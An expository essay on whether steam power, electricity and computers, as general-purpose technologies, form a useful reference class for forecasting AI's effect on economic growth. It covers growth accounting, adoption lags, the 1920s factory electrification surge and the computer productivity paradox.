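# General-purpose technologies as a reference class for AI's economic impact

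## What a general-purpose technology is, and how a reference class yields a forecast

To forecast how much artificial intelligence (AI) will add to economic growth, and when, many economists start from earlier general-purpose technologies. These are technologies that are used across most of the economy, keep improving, and prompt further inventions in the sectors that use them. The usual examples are steam power, electricity and computers. Each took decades to raise productivity, and none added much more than about a percentage point to yearly growth. If AI belongs to this group, the group's record gives a first estimate of its effect.

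A first estimate would help because published forecasts differ widely. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reviews several. At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add around 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Economists at the OECD estimated 0.4 to 1.3 points a year over ten years. Others think growth could become explosive, often defined as more than 30 percent a year for the whole economy.

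Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues also surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and yearly economic growth of about 2.5 percent, barely above the recent rate. The economists most often explained this small effect by the slow and uneven spread of new technology, citing electrification, cars and personal computers as precedents. A good part of the mainstream forecast therefore rests on the comparison with earlier general-purpose technologies.

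### The three marks of a general-purpose technology

The standard definition of a general-purpose technology comes from Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a 1992 working paper that became a journal article in 1995. Such a technology spreads to most sectors, keeps improving so that costs keep falling for its users, and makes invention easier in the sectors that adopt it.

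Bresnahan and Trajtenberg called this last property innovational complementarity: when the core technology improves, research and development in the sectors that use it becomes more productive. One of their examples was the electric motor, whose effect on American factories David and Wright (1999) describe in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. In older factories, heavy overhead shafts and belts carried power from a central source to the machines. Owners had to place machines where the shafts ran and brace the walls to support the equipment. At first, many owners kept this arrangement and added an electric motor for each group of machines. The larger gain came when engineers gave every machine its own motor. A factory could then be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order that material passed through them, and managers could rearrange one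 department without shutting down the rest. Engineers still had to design these new layouts, but the motor made that work worthwhile.

Inventions that depend on the core technology can also make it more useful. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of cloud computing, which depends on computers and keeps each one in use for more of the time.

Innovational complementarity is a reason to expect large but delayed gains. Firms first have to make complementary investments, which are the spending on redesign, training, software and new processes that a technology needs before it pays off. The definition of a general-purpose technology is looser than it looks, and economists disagree about which technologies meet it. David and Wright were already worried in 1999 that the lists of these technologies had grown too long.

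### From past cases to a forecast

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used the term "outside view" for forecasting from the outcomes of similar cases before looking at the details of the case at hand. Those similar cases are the reference class. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman gives an example from the 1970s, when he assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how much longer it would take, and the guesses ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

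Kahneman calls the accuracy of that second forecast a fluke. His general claim is only that a well-chosen reference class gives a rough idea of the answer, which the forecaster can then adjust for whatever is special about the new case.

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out the procedure in three steps:

1. Choose a class of past cases, broad enough for statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the cases to be comparable.
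2. Tabulate how those cases turned out.
3. Place the new case in that distribution of outcomes.

Flyvbjerg studied transport. Rail projects had overrun their cost forecasts by 44.7 percent on average, so the planner of a new railway should start by adding about that much to the engineers' estimate.

For AI, the reference class is earlier general-purpose technologies, and the table has three columns. The first gives the lag between a technology's arrival and its main effect on productivity. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) puts this lag at about 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. The second gives the adoption curve, the share of firms or workers using the technology in each year after its launch. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) found that 40 to 50 percent of workers were using each of personal computers, the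 internet, smartphones and cloud computing by the end of its first decade, after which adoption slowed sharply. The paper used this history to set the pace of adoption in its AI forecast. The third column gives the growth increment, the number of percentage points the technology added to annual growth while it spread.

The method has known weaknesses that matter here. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Practitioners also want far more cases than economic history offers. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, recommends at least 20 to 30. Three cases are closer to what Kokotajlo, in *Taboo "Outside View"*, calls an analogy, which is like a reference class but with lower standards.

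### How economists measure the growth increment

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise through capital deepening, which means more capital per worker, or because the workforce becomes more skilled. Economists attribute the growth that remains after accounting for labour and capital to total factor productivity.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives a recent American example. In 2025 labour productivity in private business outside farming grew by 2.2 percent. The Bureau attributes 0.9 points of that to capital deepening, 0.4 to changes in the make-up of the workforce and 0.8 to total factor productivity. (The parts miss the total by a tenth because of rounding.)

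Dividing growth up like this is growth accounting. In its simplest form the equation is:

ΔY/Y = α × ΔK/K + (1 − α) × ΔL/L + ΔA/A

Here Y is output, K is capital and L is labour, and each fraction is a yearly growth rate. The weight α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and 1 − α is the labour share, which goes to workers. Income shares can serve as weights because, in competitive markets, an input earns roughly what it adds to output. The last term, ΔA/A, is growth in total factor productivity. Statisticians can't observe it directly, so they calculate it by subtracting the weighted growth of capital and labour from output growth. The remainder includes better technology, economies of scale, the movement of resources between firms and anything else that raises output from the same inputs.

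To estimate what one technology adds to growth, economists split capital into kinds and multiply each kind's growth rate by its share of national income. Suppose a new kind of capital earns 2 percent of national income and its quantity grows 20 percent a year, while hours worked stay constant. It then adds 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 percentage points a year to growth. Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) put the contribution of computer hardware at a similar 0.46 points a year in the late 1990s, when computer prices were falling by nearly 28 percent a year. Young technologies add little to growth partly because their income shares are small. If the new capital earns 0.1 percent of income, even growth of 50 percent a year adds 0.05 points.

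Besides capital deepening, Crafts, who applied the method to steam, counts productivity gains in supplying the new technology and allows for gains among its users when they reorganise their work, as the factory owners did. Much of the effect of innovational complementarity should appear in these users' gains, which are the hardest to measure because total factor productivity combines them with every unrelated advance. Crafts did not estimate them for steam, and neither did the study of computers that he used for comparison. The growth increments in the historical table may therefore leave out part of what makes these technologies a class.

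They also don't measure how much slower growth would have been without the technology. Without computers, firms would have spent some of the money on other equipment, which would also have contributed to growth. Crafts says explicitly that growth accounting does not settle this harder question.

AI forecasts also differ in what they measure. Acemoglu's 0.07 points refer to total factor productivity, while the OECD's 0.4 to 1.3 points refer to labour productivity, which also includes capital deepening. This accounts for some of the gap between them. Much of the spending on AI will show up as capital in American statistics. *AI and the rise of software investment* (Maharaj, Forshay and Redmond, 2026) explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics captures AI use implicitly, through its measure of software.

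### A higher level or faster growth

A technology can raise the level of output once or raise its growth rate from then on. The two effects can look identical for the first several years.

Suppose an economy would otherwise grow 2 percent a year, and a new technology makes it 5 percent more productive once everyone has adopted it. If adoption proceeds evenly over ten years, growth runs at about 2.5 percent for those ten years. Growth then returns to 2 percent because nobody is left to adopt the technology, but output stays 5 percent above its old path. The table compares this with a technology that raises growth to 2.5 percent permanently.

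| Output, starting from 100 | Year 10 | Year 20 | Year 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new technology | 121.9 | 148.6 | 269.2 |
| One-time gain of 5 percent, spread over ten years | 128.0 | 156.0 | 282.6 |
| Growth of 2.5 percent for good | 128.0 | 163.9 | 343.7 |

At year ten, nobody could use the output figures to distinguish the two technologies. By year fifty, the lasting rise in growth has made the economy 28 percent larger than it would have been, while the one-time gain has made it 5 percent larger.

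Several well-known AI forecasts, including those from the OECD and the bank Goldman Sachs, stop at ten years, so they leave open which of these paths they describe and whether growth later falls back. The compilation *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) quotes the Goldman Sachs estimate as just under 1.5 percentage points a year for the ten years after businesses have widely adopted AI. *AI and Future Growth* (2026), on the blog Conversable Economist, calculates that the top of the OECD range, an extra 1.3 percentage points a year, would leave the American economy about 13 percent larger after ten years, or slightly more with compounding.

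Arnon's forecast runs past ten years, and it is almost entirely a level effect. AI's contribution to yearly growth in total factor productivity peaks at about 0.2 points in 2032, then shrinks as firms run out of tasks worth handing over to AI. Output is 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3.7 percent higher by 2075. A lasting boost of a little under 0.04 points a year remains, because the sectors that use AI most also have faster productivity growth and come to make up more of the economy. But Arnon's method leaves out new products and any effect of AI on innovation, so the boost fades in large part because of how the calculation works.

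The effect of general-purpose technologies falls between the two paths in the table. Baily and colleagues describe it as a series of overlapping level gains, in which each improvement or new use starts another round of adoption before the last has finished. This can keep growth high for a long time, but Crafts notes that the boost fades once the technology has little scope left, and that growth may then slow if no successor is ready. For a sustained rise in the growth rate, Baily and colleagues point to technologies that make research more productive.

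### Three views on AI

One group of economists expects AI to follow the earlier pattern, spreading over decades and adding at most about a percentage point to yearly growth before the effect fades. Others accept that AI is a general-purpose technology but expect its gains to come sooner or last longer, because firms can run it on computers and networks they already have and because it can help with research. A third group denies that AI belongs in the class. They argue that it can replace labour broadly and speed up its own improvement, so growth could far exceed anything steam, electricity or computers produced.

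## Steam power and electricity: how long the gains took

The belief that general-purpose technologies raise productivity slowly rests mostly on the histories of steam power in Britain and electric motors in American factories. In both, people had working machines for decades before productivity rose much, but the delays had different causes. James Watt's kind of steam engine was an expensive way to power machinery for most of its first eighty years. Electric motors worked well much sooner, but manufacturers then took a generation to build factories that suited them.

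### Why steam was slow

Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, when mines were already using Thomas Newcomen's cruder engine from 1712. Three decades later, water was still Britain's main source of mechanical power. Crafts gives about 35,000 horsepower for steam in 1800 and 120,000 for water. Steam did not catch up until 1830, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower and steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital stock. Steam power then grew to about 2 million horsepower in 1870 and 9.7 million in 1907. But even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services outside transport used hardly any.

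Cost was the main obstacle to the spread of steam power. A textile mill near Manchester, where coal was cheap, paid about £20 a year for each horsepower of steam in 1800, and the same in 1830. Many mill owners could get power from a river for less. After 1830, the price of steam fell to about £13 in 1850, £8 in 1870 and £4 in 1910.

Much of that fall came from burning less coal. Work that took a Newcomen engine 30 pounds of coal took a Watt engine 12.5. Watt's engines used low-pressure steam. The next big saving came from high-pressure steam, which cut coal use for the same work to about 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 pounds by the early twentieth. Engineers in Cornwall were building high-pressure engines early in the nineteenth century because coal was so expensive for the tin mines there. High pressure did not become worthwhile for textile mills until a better boiler,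 the Lancashire, appeared in the early 1840s.

The study of heat did not explain why high pressure saves fuel until after 1850. Engineers then worked much harder to raise pressures, and the highest steam pressure in textile mills rose from 60 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 200 in 1900.

Steam spread no more quickly in the United States. It became cheaper than water power for manufacturers in most locations only in the 1850s, and it overtook water in total horsepower in the 1860s.

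### What steam added to British growth

Crafts estimates how much steam contributed to British labour productivity growth by combining capital deepening with the savings from cheaper steam power and rail transport. The table gives these estimates in percentage points per year.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | All steam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
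| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

The first two rows cover most of what people call the industrial revolution, and steam contributed almost nothing to it. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts 2002) cites a calculation by the historian von Tunzelmann that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower if Watt had never invented his engine.

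Steam horsepower per worker rose by roughly 4 to 5 percent a year in every period in the table, but steam's share of national income grew over time. Before 1800, income from stationary engines was 0.1 percent of national income, so growth of 4.3 percent a year in horsepower per worker added 0.001 × 4.3 = 0.004 percentage points through capital deepening. After 1870, the share was 2.2 percent, and growth of 3.9 percent a year added 0.022 × 3.9 = 0.09 points.

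Railways account for two-thirds of steam's contribution at its peak. The Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the railways' capital was worth 30 percent of a year's GDP. Crafts includes railways because they at first depended entirely on steam engines, which seems right for a technology whose importance lies in its spread to new uses. But including them changes both the size and the timing of steam's estimated contribution. Stationary engines alone never added more than 0.14 points, and they added the most in the last period, which began a century after Watt's patent.

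The contribution from cheaper steam power takes only a few lines to work out. For 1870 to 1910, Crafts started with the yearly cost of one horsepower in 1900 prices, which fell from £7.9 to £4.0:

£7.9 − £4.0 = £3.9 saved per horsepower

£3.9 × 9.659 million horsepower = £37.67 million, or 1.84 percent of GDP

1.84 ÷ 40 years = about 0.05 percentage points a year

The price of the country's main source of industrial power halved over forty years, which added 0.05 percentage points to yearly growth. Capital deepening added another 0.09 points, for the total of 0.14 in the table.

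This kind of calculation overstates the saving by assuming that users would have bought all 9.659 million horsepower at the 1870 price, when some would have managed with less. It also understates the benefit by leaving out whatever users gained from reorganising their work around steam. Crafts thinks those gains were negligible before 1850. Inventors had developed all the famous textile machines for other sources of power, and canals had allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow into industrial cities before the railways came.

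He is less sure about the later decades. The Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, delivered power more smoothly and may have helped manufacturers concentrate production in larger plants and cities. Steamships lowered the cost of trade. Nobody has a good figure for these effects, but most of them would fall after 1850, so counting them would raise steam's total contribution without making it come any sooner.

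### From one large motor to many small ones

Electricity changed how factories worked much more than steam did. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, points out that mill owners who moved from water to steam kept their old methods of carrying power to the machines. They switched because they wanted an engine that could run in dry seasons and away from rivers, or one that cost less. The electric motor eventually let factory owners redesign the building, but few did so at first.

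The best-known account of this delay is economic historian Paul David's 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electric generator). Light bulbs were available by 1879, and generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881, according to the summary in History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. Yet at the turn of the century, only 3 percent of homes used electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving factory machinery, according to *The Dynamo the Computer and ChatGPT*, a newsletter essay on David's work.

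Devine used engineering journals of the time to trace what happened inside the factories. In the older factories, all the overhead shafting turned all day, however few machines were in use. A broken shaft could stop a whole room. Belts between floors ran through holes in the ceiling that let fire spread.

Factories probably first used electric motors to drive machines in 1883. Most early adopters put a large motor where the steam engine had been and changed nothing else on the factory floor. At a Connecticut textile mill in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. The mill drew its power from a dam upriver. The main attraction of the new system was that a factory could use cheap water power without standing next to the water. Small workshops also saved money, because small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel. Large plants with their own coal supply usually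 found steam cheaper.

In the 1890s some manufacturers moved to group drive, with one motor for each group of machines. At General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, 43 motors turned about a mile of shafting in some 40 departments. Managers could switch off a department that had no work, and less power was lost to friction. Coal use typically fell by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel for power was only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production, so the saving was between 0.1 and 0.75 percent of total cost. Group drive also lowered fire insurance premiums and gave manufacturers more freedom to set up specialised workshops, among other benefits, which Devine judges at least as important as the coal savings.

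Giving every machine its own motor, which engineers called unit drive, usually made a plant somewhat more expensive to equip. Each motor had to handle its machine's peak load, while a shared motor only had to meet the average demand of its group, so a plant with unit drive might need five to seven times as much motor capacity. But lighter buildings and lower spending on energy and maintenance often made unit drive slightly cheaper overall.

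The big gain was in output. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised production by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from early enthusiasts and surely overstate the average gain, but even a tenth of the reported gain would have been worth several times the coal saving.

Some of the extra output came from better factory layouts, and some from the clear space overhead. Without shafts and belts in the way, cranes could reach any part of the plant. One engineer remarked in 1895 that putting work into a machine and taking it out often took longer than the cutting. Workers could also take portable tools to a large workpiece. Machines ran at steadier speeds because belts no longer slipped. When a motor failed, only one machine stopped. A growing firm could add a new wing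 without rehanging its shafts or halting production.

Engineers knew all this by about 1901, but unit drive became common only in the 1920s, partly because toolmakers still designed most machines for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their models to individual motors. The supply of electricity was another reason. In 1909 factories generated the power for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves. Large steam turbines then made central power stations much cheaper, and by 1919 utilities supplied the power for 57 percent of motor capacity. David and Wright add that the real price of utility power fell substantially only between 1914 and 1917.

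They attribute most of the delay, however, to existing buildings. An owner with a serviceable factory full of shafts had little reason to knock it down, so the best layouts had to wait for new plants. In 1926 an engineer at General Electric was still recommending group drive for many uses. A few old factories, including a shoe factory in Maine, were still using electric motors to turn their line shafts in the 1960s.

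### The surge of the 1920s

Manufacturers built the new plants after the First World War, and productivity rose as they did. Total factor productivity in American manufacturing had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. David and Wright report that it grew by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929, while electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 to nearly 80 percent.

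Two features of the surge point to electricity as a cause. First, productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause. Second, factories began to need less capital for each unit of output. This ratio had risen in all 17 major industry groups between 1899 and 1909, and it fell in all but two during the 1920s. Electrification would have lowered it by making buildings cheaper, eliminating shafting and speeding up the flow of materials, and industries that electrified more tended to show larger gains in output per unit of capital.

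Electricity's share of factory power is a poor guide to the size of the productivity gain, though. By 1919 motors supplied more than half of factory power, yet productivity had hardly grown in the previous decade. The next rise in the share, of about 25 percentage points, coincided with the productivity surge. The share also doesn't distinguish a factory with one large motor driving its old shafts from one with a motor on every lathe, and the switch from the first to the second mattered most.

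David and Wright give a second cause, which popular retellings of the dynamo story tend to leave out. In the decade before 1914, more than a million Europeans a year emigrated to the United States. The First World War stopped this migration, and Congress sharply restricted immigration in the early 1920s. After 1920, industrial workers' real hourly wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and fewer workers left their jobs.

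In the 1920s, industries with large gains in output per worker tended to have large gains in output per unit of capital too. High wages alone would not explain this, because they give firms a reason to replace workers with machinery, which would have raised output per worker but lowered output per unit of capital. David and Wright conclude that high wages and electrification reinforced each other. A plant in which materials flowed quickly from machine to machine was easy to disrupt, so steady, experienced workers were worth more to its owner. Individual motors also gave workers more room to specialise and use their own judgement.

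There may have been a third cause. *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (Devine, 1982) describes the historian Alfred Chandler's argument that the surge coincided with the rise of large firms run by salaried managers, who coordinated the flow of goods better than markets had. Over five years in the 1920s, Ford cut the time it took to turn ore at the mine into a finished car from 14 days to 3.4. Electric motors helped, but so did Ford's purchases of mines and railways.

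Electrification alone therefore did not cause the surge, and 5 percent a year is not an estimate of what electricity can do. As a partial check, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) compares the United States with Britain and Japan. In British manufacturing, total factor productivity growth rose from 0.6 percent a year before the First World War to 1.9 percent in 1924 to 1937. Capital per unit of output fell in every branch of British manufacturing, as it had in most of American industry. Electrification again looks like a common influence, but the comparable American growth rate rose from 0.7 to 5.3 percent, so Britain's acceleration was less than a third as large.

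Britain also had electric motors, but its productivity surge was much smaller than that of the United States. Wages can't explain the difference, because manufacturing pay rose by about 4.5 percent a year relative to wholesale prices in both countries between 1913 and 1924. Pay jumped in many countries at this time, so American immigration law can't be the only reason it jumped in the United States. David and Wright suggest that American firms had more practice with high wages and could hire from a growing supply of high-school graduates. Britain also had a weak economy in the 1920s, with an overvalued pound and shrinking export markets.

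The Japanese figures are harder to use because two sets of estimates conflict. One puts manufacturing productivity growth at 2.2 percent a year before 1920, 4.3 percent in the 1920s and 2.2 percent in the 1930s, which is consistent with gains from electrification in the 1920s. The other shows slower growth in the 1920s than in the years before and after. David and Wright prefer the first because it adjusts for hours worked and for how fully factories used their equipment. The evidence on small workshops is firmer. Small Japanese weavers could not afford the high fixed costs of steam engines, but small electric motors let them move straight from hand looms to power looms.

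*Engines of Power* (2021), a study of electricity, AI and military strength, notes that the economic historians Ristuccia and Solomou cast doubt in 2014 on the productivity benefits of electrification. It still accepts that there was a general boost, based on evidence beyond the use of electricity alone. It also notes that German manufacturers adopted electric power about as fast as American ones. Yet David and Wright observe that the United States widened its lead over Germany in output per worker during the 1920s. Engineers' records from the factory floor seem to make a strong case that unit drive brought some benefit, but the size of the benefit for a whole country is much less certain.

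### How much electricity added compared with steam

Total factor productivity rose by 76 percent in manufacturing over the 1920s, but by 22 percent in the private economy as a whole and 14 percent on farms. The growth increment in a reference class has to cover the whole economy.

Crafts (2002) estimates that electricity added 0.54 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth outside farming between 1899 and 1929, about a quarter of the total. He compares this with 0.24 points for British steam between 1830 and 1860 and concludes that electricity raised productivity sooner and by more.

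Crafts counts gains to users in his estimate for electricity but not in his estimate for steam. Of electricity's 0.54 points, 0.24 come from electrical equipment, 0.06 from productivity gains in the electrical industries, and 0.24 from users reorganising their factories. He bases the gains to users on David and Wright's companion paper of 1999, *Early twentieth century productivity growth dynamics*. Without them, electricity contributed 0.30 points, only slightly more than steam in 1830 to 1860 and less than the 0.38 points that steam added in its best twenty years. Electricity's lead over steam thus depends on the gains to users, which David and Wright attribute partly to changes in the labour market.

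On either count, the gain is well under one percentage point a year. Even if Crafts had missed half of electricity's effect, the corrected figure would be about 1.1 points. This result is fairly robust for forecasting the size of AI's effect from these two cases, but the lags are much less robust.

### Where the eighty and the forty years come from

Crafts counts a lag of about 80 years for steam, starting from Watt's engine, and 40 years for electricity, starting from the first commercial generating stations. Both figures are reasonable, but each depends on the starting event. The table shows the lags from different starting events, using his approximate end dates of 1850 for steam and 1920 for electricity.

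| Starting event | Year | Years until the main gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomen's steam engine | 1712 | 138 |
| Watt's patent | 1769 | 81 |
| Steam matches water power in Britain | 1830 | 20 |
| Generating stations in New York and London | 1881 | 39 |
| First probable use of a motor to drive factory machines | 1883 | 37 |
| Alternating-current motors go on sale | 1892 | 28 |
| American utilities' capacity passes that of industry's own plants | 1914 | 6 |

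Each of these starting points is defensible. Newcomen's engine was a commercial product that did useful work. Watt's was the first to suit a wide range of uses, although for decades most users still found water power cheaper. The alternating-current motor was smaller, simpler and cheaper than the direct-current motors before it, and it ran on the type of current that utilities came to supply. That makes 1892 a reasonable alternative to 1881 as the date when a practical factory motor arrived.

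The length of the delay also depends on the end point chosen. In the 2004 published version of his steam paper, Crafts puts the peak effect about 100 years after Watt's invention. The earlier version's 80 years run to the start of the
period of strong effects, and the 100 years run to its end. For electricity, his average over 1899 to 1929 doesn't show when the gains came. Most of the factory gains came in the last ten of those thirty years.

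Crafts also infers that the wait has been getting shorter from one general-purpose technology to the next. That is true if the wait is counted from Watt's patent and the first power stations, but not if steam's is counted from 1830, when the first major railway opened, because steam was adding 0.20 points a year over the next two decades, most of it from railways. The wait also differs between countries. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories were about as electrified as America's. David and Wright attribute this to Britain electrifying later, which let its firms copy a finished system and avoid earlier mistakes.

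Anyone who applies a 40-year lag to AI faces the same choice of starting date. The 40 years ended in the 1990s if they began with the first AI programs of the 1950s, and will end in 2062 if they began with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The histories are more useful for showing what ended each delay. Steam began to matter economically once railways gave it a large new use and better boilers made it cheap. Factory electrification produced large gains once utilities sold cheap power and firms were building new plants. In both cases the large gains came within about twenty years of those changes, regardless of how long the technology had already been in use.

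## Computers, the productivity paradox and uncounted investment

Computers are the most recent case in the class, and economists have much better data on them than on steam engines or electric motors. For years, the data seemed to show that computers achieved little. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call it the productivity paradox when a technology is plainly in use but productivity statistics show little gain.

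The figures of the time supported him. *Beyond Computation* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) cites research on American service companies between 1977 and 1989, which found that computer investment per white-collar worker rose several hundred percent with no discernible rise in output per worker. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) reports that labour productivity in nonfarm business grew by 1.4 percent a year from 1974 to 1990, 1.6 percent from 1991 to 1995, and 2.7 percent from 1996 to 1999.

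The surge ended around 2004. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) report in *The Productivity J-Curve* that American total factor productivity grew 1.6 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and 0.4 percent a year from 2005 to 2017. They calculate that GDP would have been about $3.5 trillion higher at the end of 2017 if the earlier pace had continued. Syverson (2022), in slides with the same title, reports that productivity growth slowed after 2004 in 27 of 32 OECD countries. Economists therefore have to explain both why the surge came so late and why it lasted only about ten years.

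### Using computers and making them

Oliner and Sichel of the Federal Reserve Board asked how much of the surge came from information technology, which they defined as computer hardware, software and communication equipment. They used growth accounting and separated the firms that use computers from those that make them. They inferred the makers' productivity growth from prices. If chips keep getting cheaper while the cost of labour and materials holds steady, chip makers must be getting more out of their inputs.

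Labour productivity growth was 1.05 percentage points a year higher in 1996–99 than in 1991–95. The table gives one estimate of where the increase came from.

| Source of the speed-up | Percentage points a year |
| --- | --- |
| More information technology per hour worked | 0.46 |
| Productivity in making computers and the chips inside them | 0.26 |
| Productivity in making other chips | 0.11 |
| More of other kinds of capital per hour worked | 0.04 |
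| Changes in the make-up of the workforce | −0.13 |
| Total factor productivity in the rest of business | 0.32 |

(The parts add up to 1.06 because of rounding.) Using information technology accounts for about 44 percent of the speed-up. Making computers accounts for about 25 percent, even though computers were only 1.3 percent of business output. Together, the two account for roughly two-thirds. Oliner and Sichel estimate that online commerce had added well under 0.1 percentage points a year, although popular accounts at the time gave much of the credit to the internet.

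Oliner and Sichel's estimate of 0.46 points from using computers assumes that a dollar invested in computers earns the same net return as a dollar invested in anything else, which was about 4 percent in 1997. A personal computer also lost about 30 percent of its value to depreciation that year and 34 percent to falling prices, so it had to earn a gross return of 68 percent to be worth buying. They multiply the value of the computers in use by such gross returns to get computers' share of income. If firms had wasted half the money they spent on computers, the method would still attribute the full contribution to computers, and the waste would appear as lower total factor productivity.

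In 1999 the economist Robert Gordon argued that using computers had contributed nothing to the underlying trend. He attributed much of the speed-up to the temporary effect of the economic boom and the rest to better computer manufacturing. Revised official data then raised his estimate of the lasting speed-up to 0.5 points, of which computer manufacturing explained only 0.3. By 2001, according to Stiroh's *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, a consensus was emerging that both making and using the technology had contributed substantially. Stiroh's industry data also showed that the gains were concentrated in industries that used it heavily, which is hard to reconcile with Gordon's original view.

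### Was there a paradox?

Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, argues that computers were never a disappointment by historical standards. He compares Oliner and Sichel's results, updated to 2000, with his own estimates for steam and electricity. The figures below are contributions to yearly output growth.

| Technology | Country and period | Percentage points a year |
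| --- | --- | --- |
| Steam | Britain, 1830–60 | 0.26 |
| Electricity | United States, 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| Information technology | United States, 1974–90 | 0.69 |
| Information technology | United States, 1991–95 | 0.79 |
| Information technology | United States, 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

Information technology was thus already contributing 0.69 points a year when Solow made his remark. Steam added at most 0.38 points a year to labour productivity growth, in 1850–70. The comparable figure for information technology in 1974–90 is 0.62, slightly lower than the one in the table but well above steam's. Crafts finds it more puzzling that economists expected more, since young technologies always start with a small share of the capital stock.

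The figure in the last row is well above the roughly one percentage point that people usually give as the upper limit for general-purpose technologies, but it covers only five years. The average over the whole period from 1974 to 2000 is about 0.9 points.

Crafts's comparison favours computers in one respect. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, so a machine that is twice as fast at the same price counts as twice as much computer, but nobody has made this adjustment for steam engines. Crafts estimates that it adds a little under 0.2 points to the computer figures. Without it, information technology before 1995 would still be far ahead of steam but only about level with electricity.

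How far computers lead also depends on whose estimates Crafts uses. Jorgenson and Stiroh found that using information technology added 0.32 points a year in 1973–90, against 0.52 for 1974–90 in the figures Crafts prefers. They used a broader measure of income, in which business computers have a smaller share. Crafts sets their figure aside because the historical data don't include the extra items in that measure, which seems reasonable. Adding the 0.17 points that came from making the equipment brings their figure to about 0.5, still ahead of steam in its best twenty years but slightly behind electricity.

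Even if Crafts is right, the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s still needs explaining. By his figures, information technology accounted for about 30 percent of growth in output per person from 1974 to 1990, so the weakness was elsewhere in the economy. In growth accounting, the slowdown appears as a fall in total factor productivity growth, which Oliner and Sichel call mysterious and do not try to explain. Crafts also concedes that the paradox was partly real, because he found no sign that computer users before the mid-1990s were gaining from reorganisation as factory owners had with electric motors.

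### Four explanations for the delay

The simplest explanation for the productivity paradox is that firms had too few computers to raise growth much. In the early 1990s the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year, but hardware accounted for only 1.4 percent of income, so it added 0.014 × 17 = 0.24 percentage points to growth. In the late 1990s the stock grew by 36 percent a year and accounted for 1.8 percent of income, so it added 0.65 points. This increase fits the timing of the surge well. But the calculation assumes that computers earned a normal rate of return, and it can't explain why users' gains from reorganisation were missing.

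A second possibility is that the gains were real but statisticians missed them. Brynjolfsson and Hitt note that firms often use computers to offer more variety, faster delivery or greater convenience, which are hard to measure. *Quantifying the Contribution of Technological Change to Economic Growth in Different Eras* (Crafts, 2003) cites the Boskin Commission, which thought that problems with price indices might hide about 0.6 percentage points a year of American output growth.

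To explain a slowdown, however, the errors would have to grow as productivity growth falls. Correcting them can also change total factor productivity less than one would expect. Crafts gives the example of British statisticians, who did not fully adjust computer and software prices for quality. Doing so would have raised GDP growth by 0.3 points a year in 1989–98 but lowered total factor productivity growth by 0.1 points, because better computers count as inputs as well as output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson cite earlier work by Syverson which found that such errors were probably too small to explain the slowdown after 2004.

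The third explanation is that firms took years to reorganise. Brynjolfsson and Hitt describe a medical products manufacturer they call MacroMed, which bought computer-controlled machinery so that it could make a wider range of products. It also dropped piece rates and let workers schedule the machines. Results were poor at first because workers kept their old habits. One said the key to productivity was to avoid stopping the machine to change products. That had been good advice for the old equipment, but defeated the purpose of the new machines and left piles of half-finished goods. Management eventually moved the equipment to a new site with a hand-picked group of young employees. Productivity rose so much that managers had the factory windows painted black to keep competitors from looking in.

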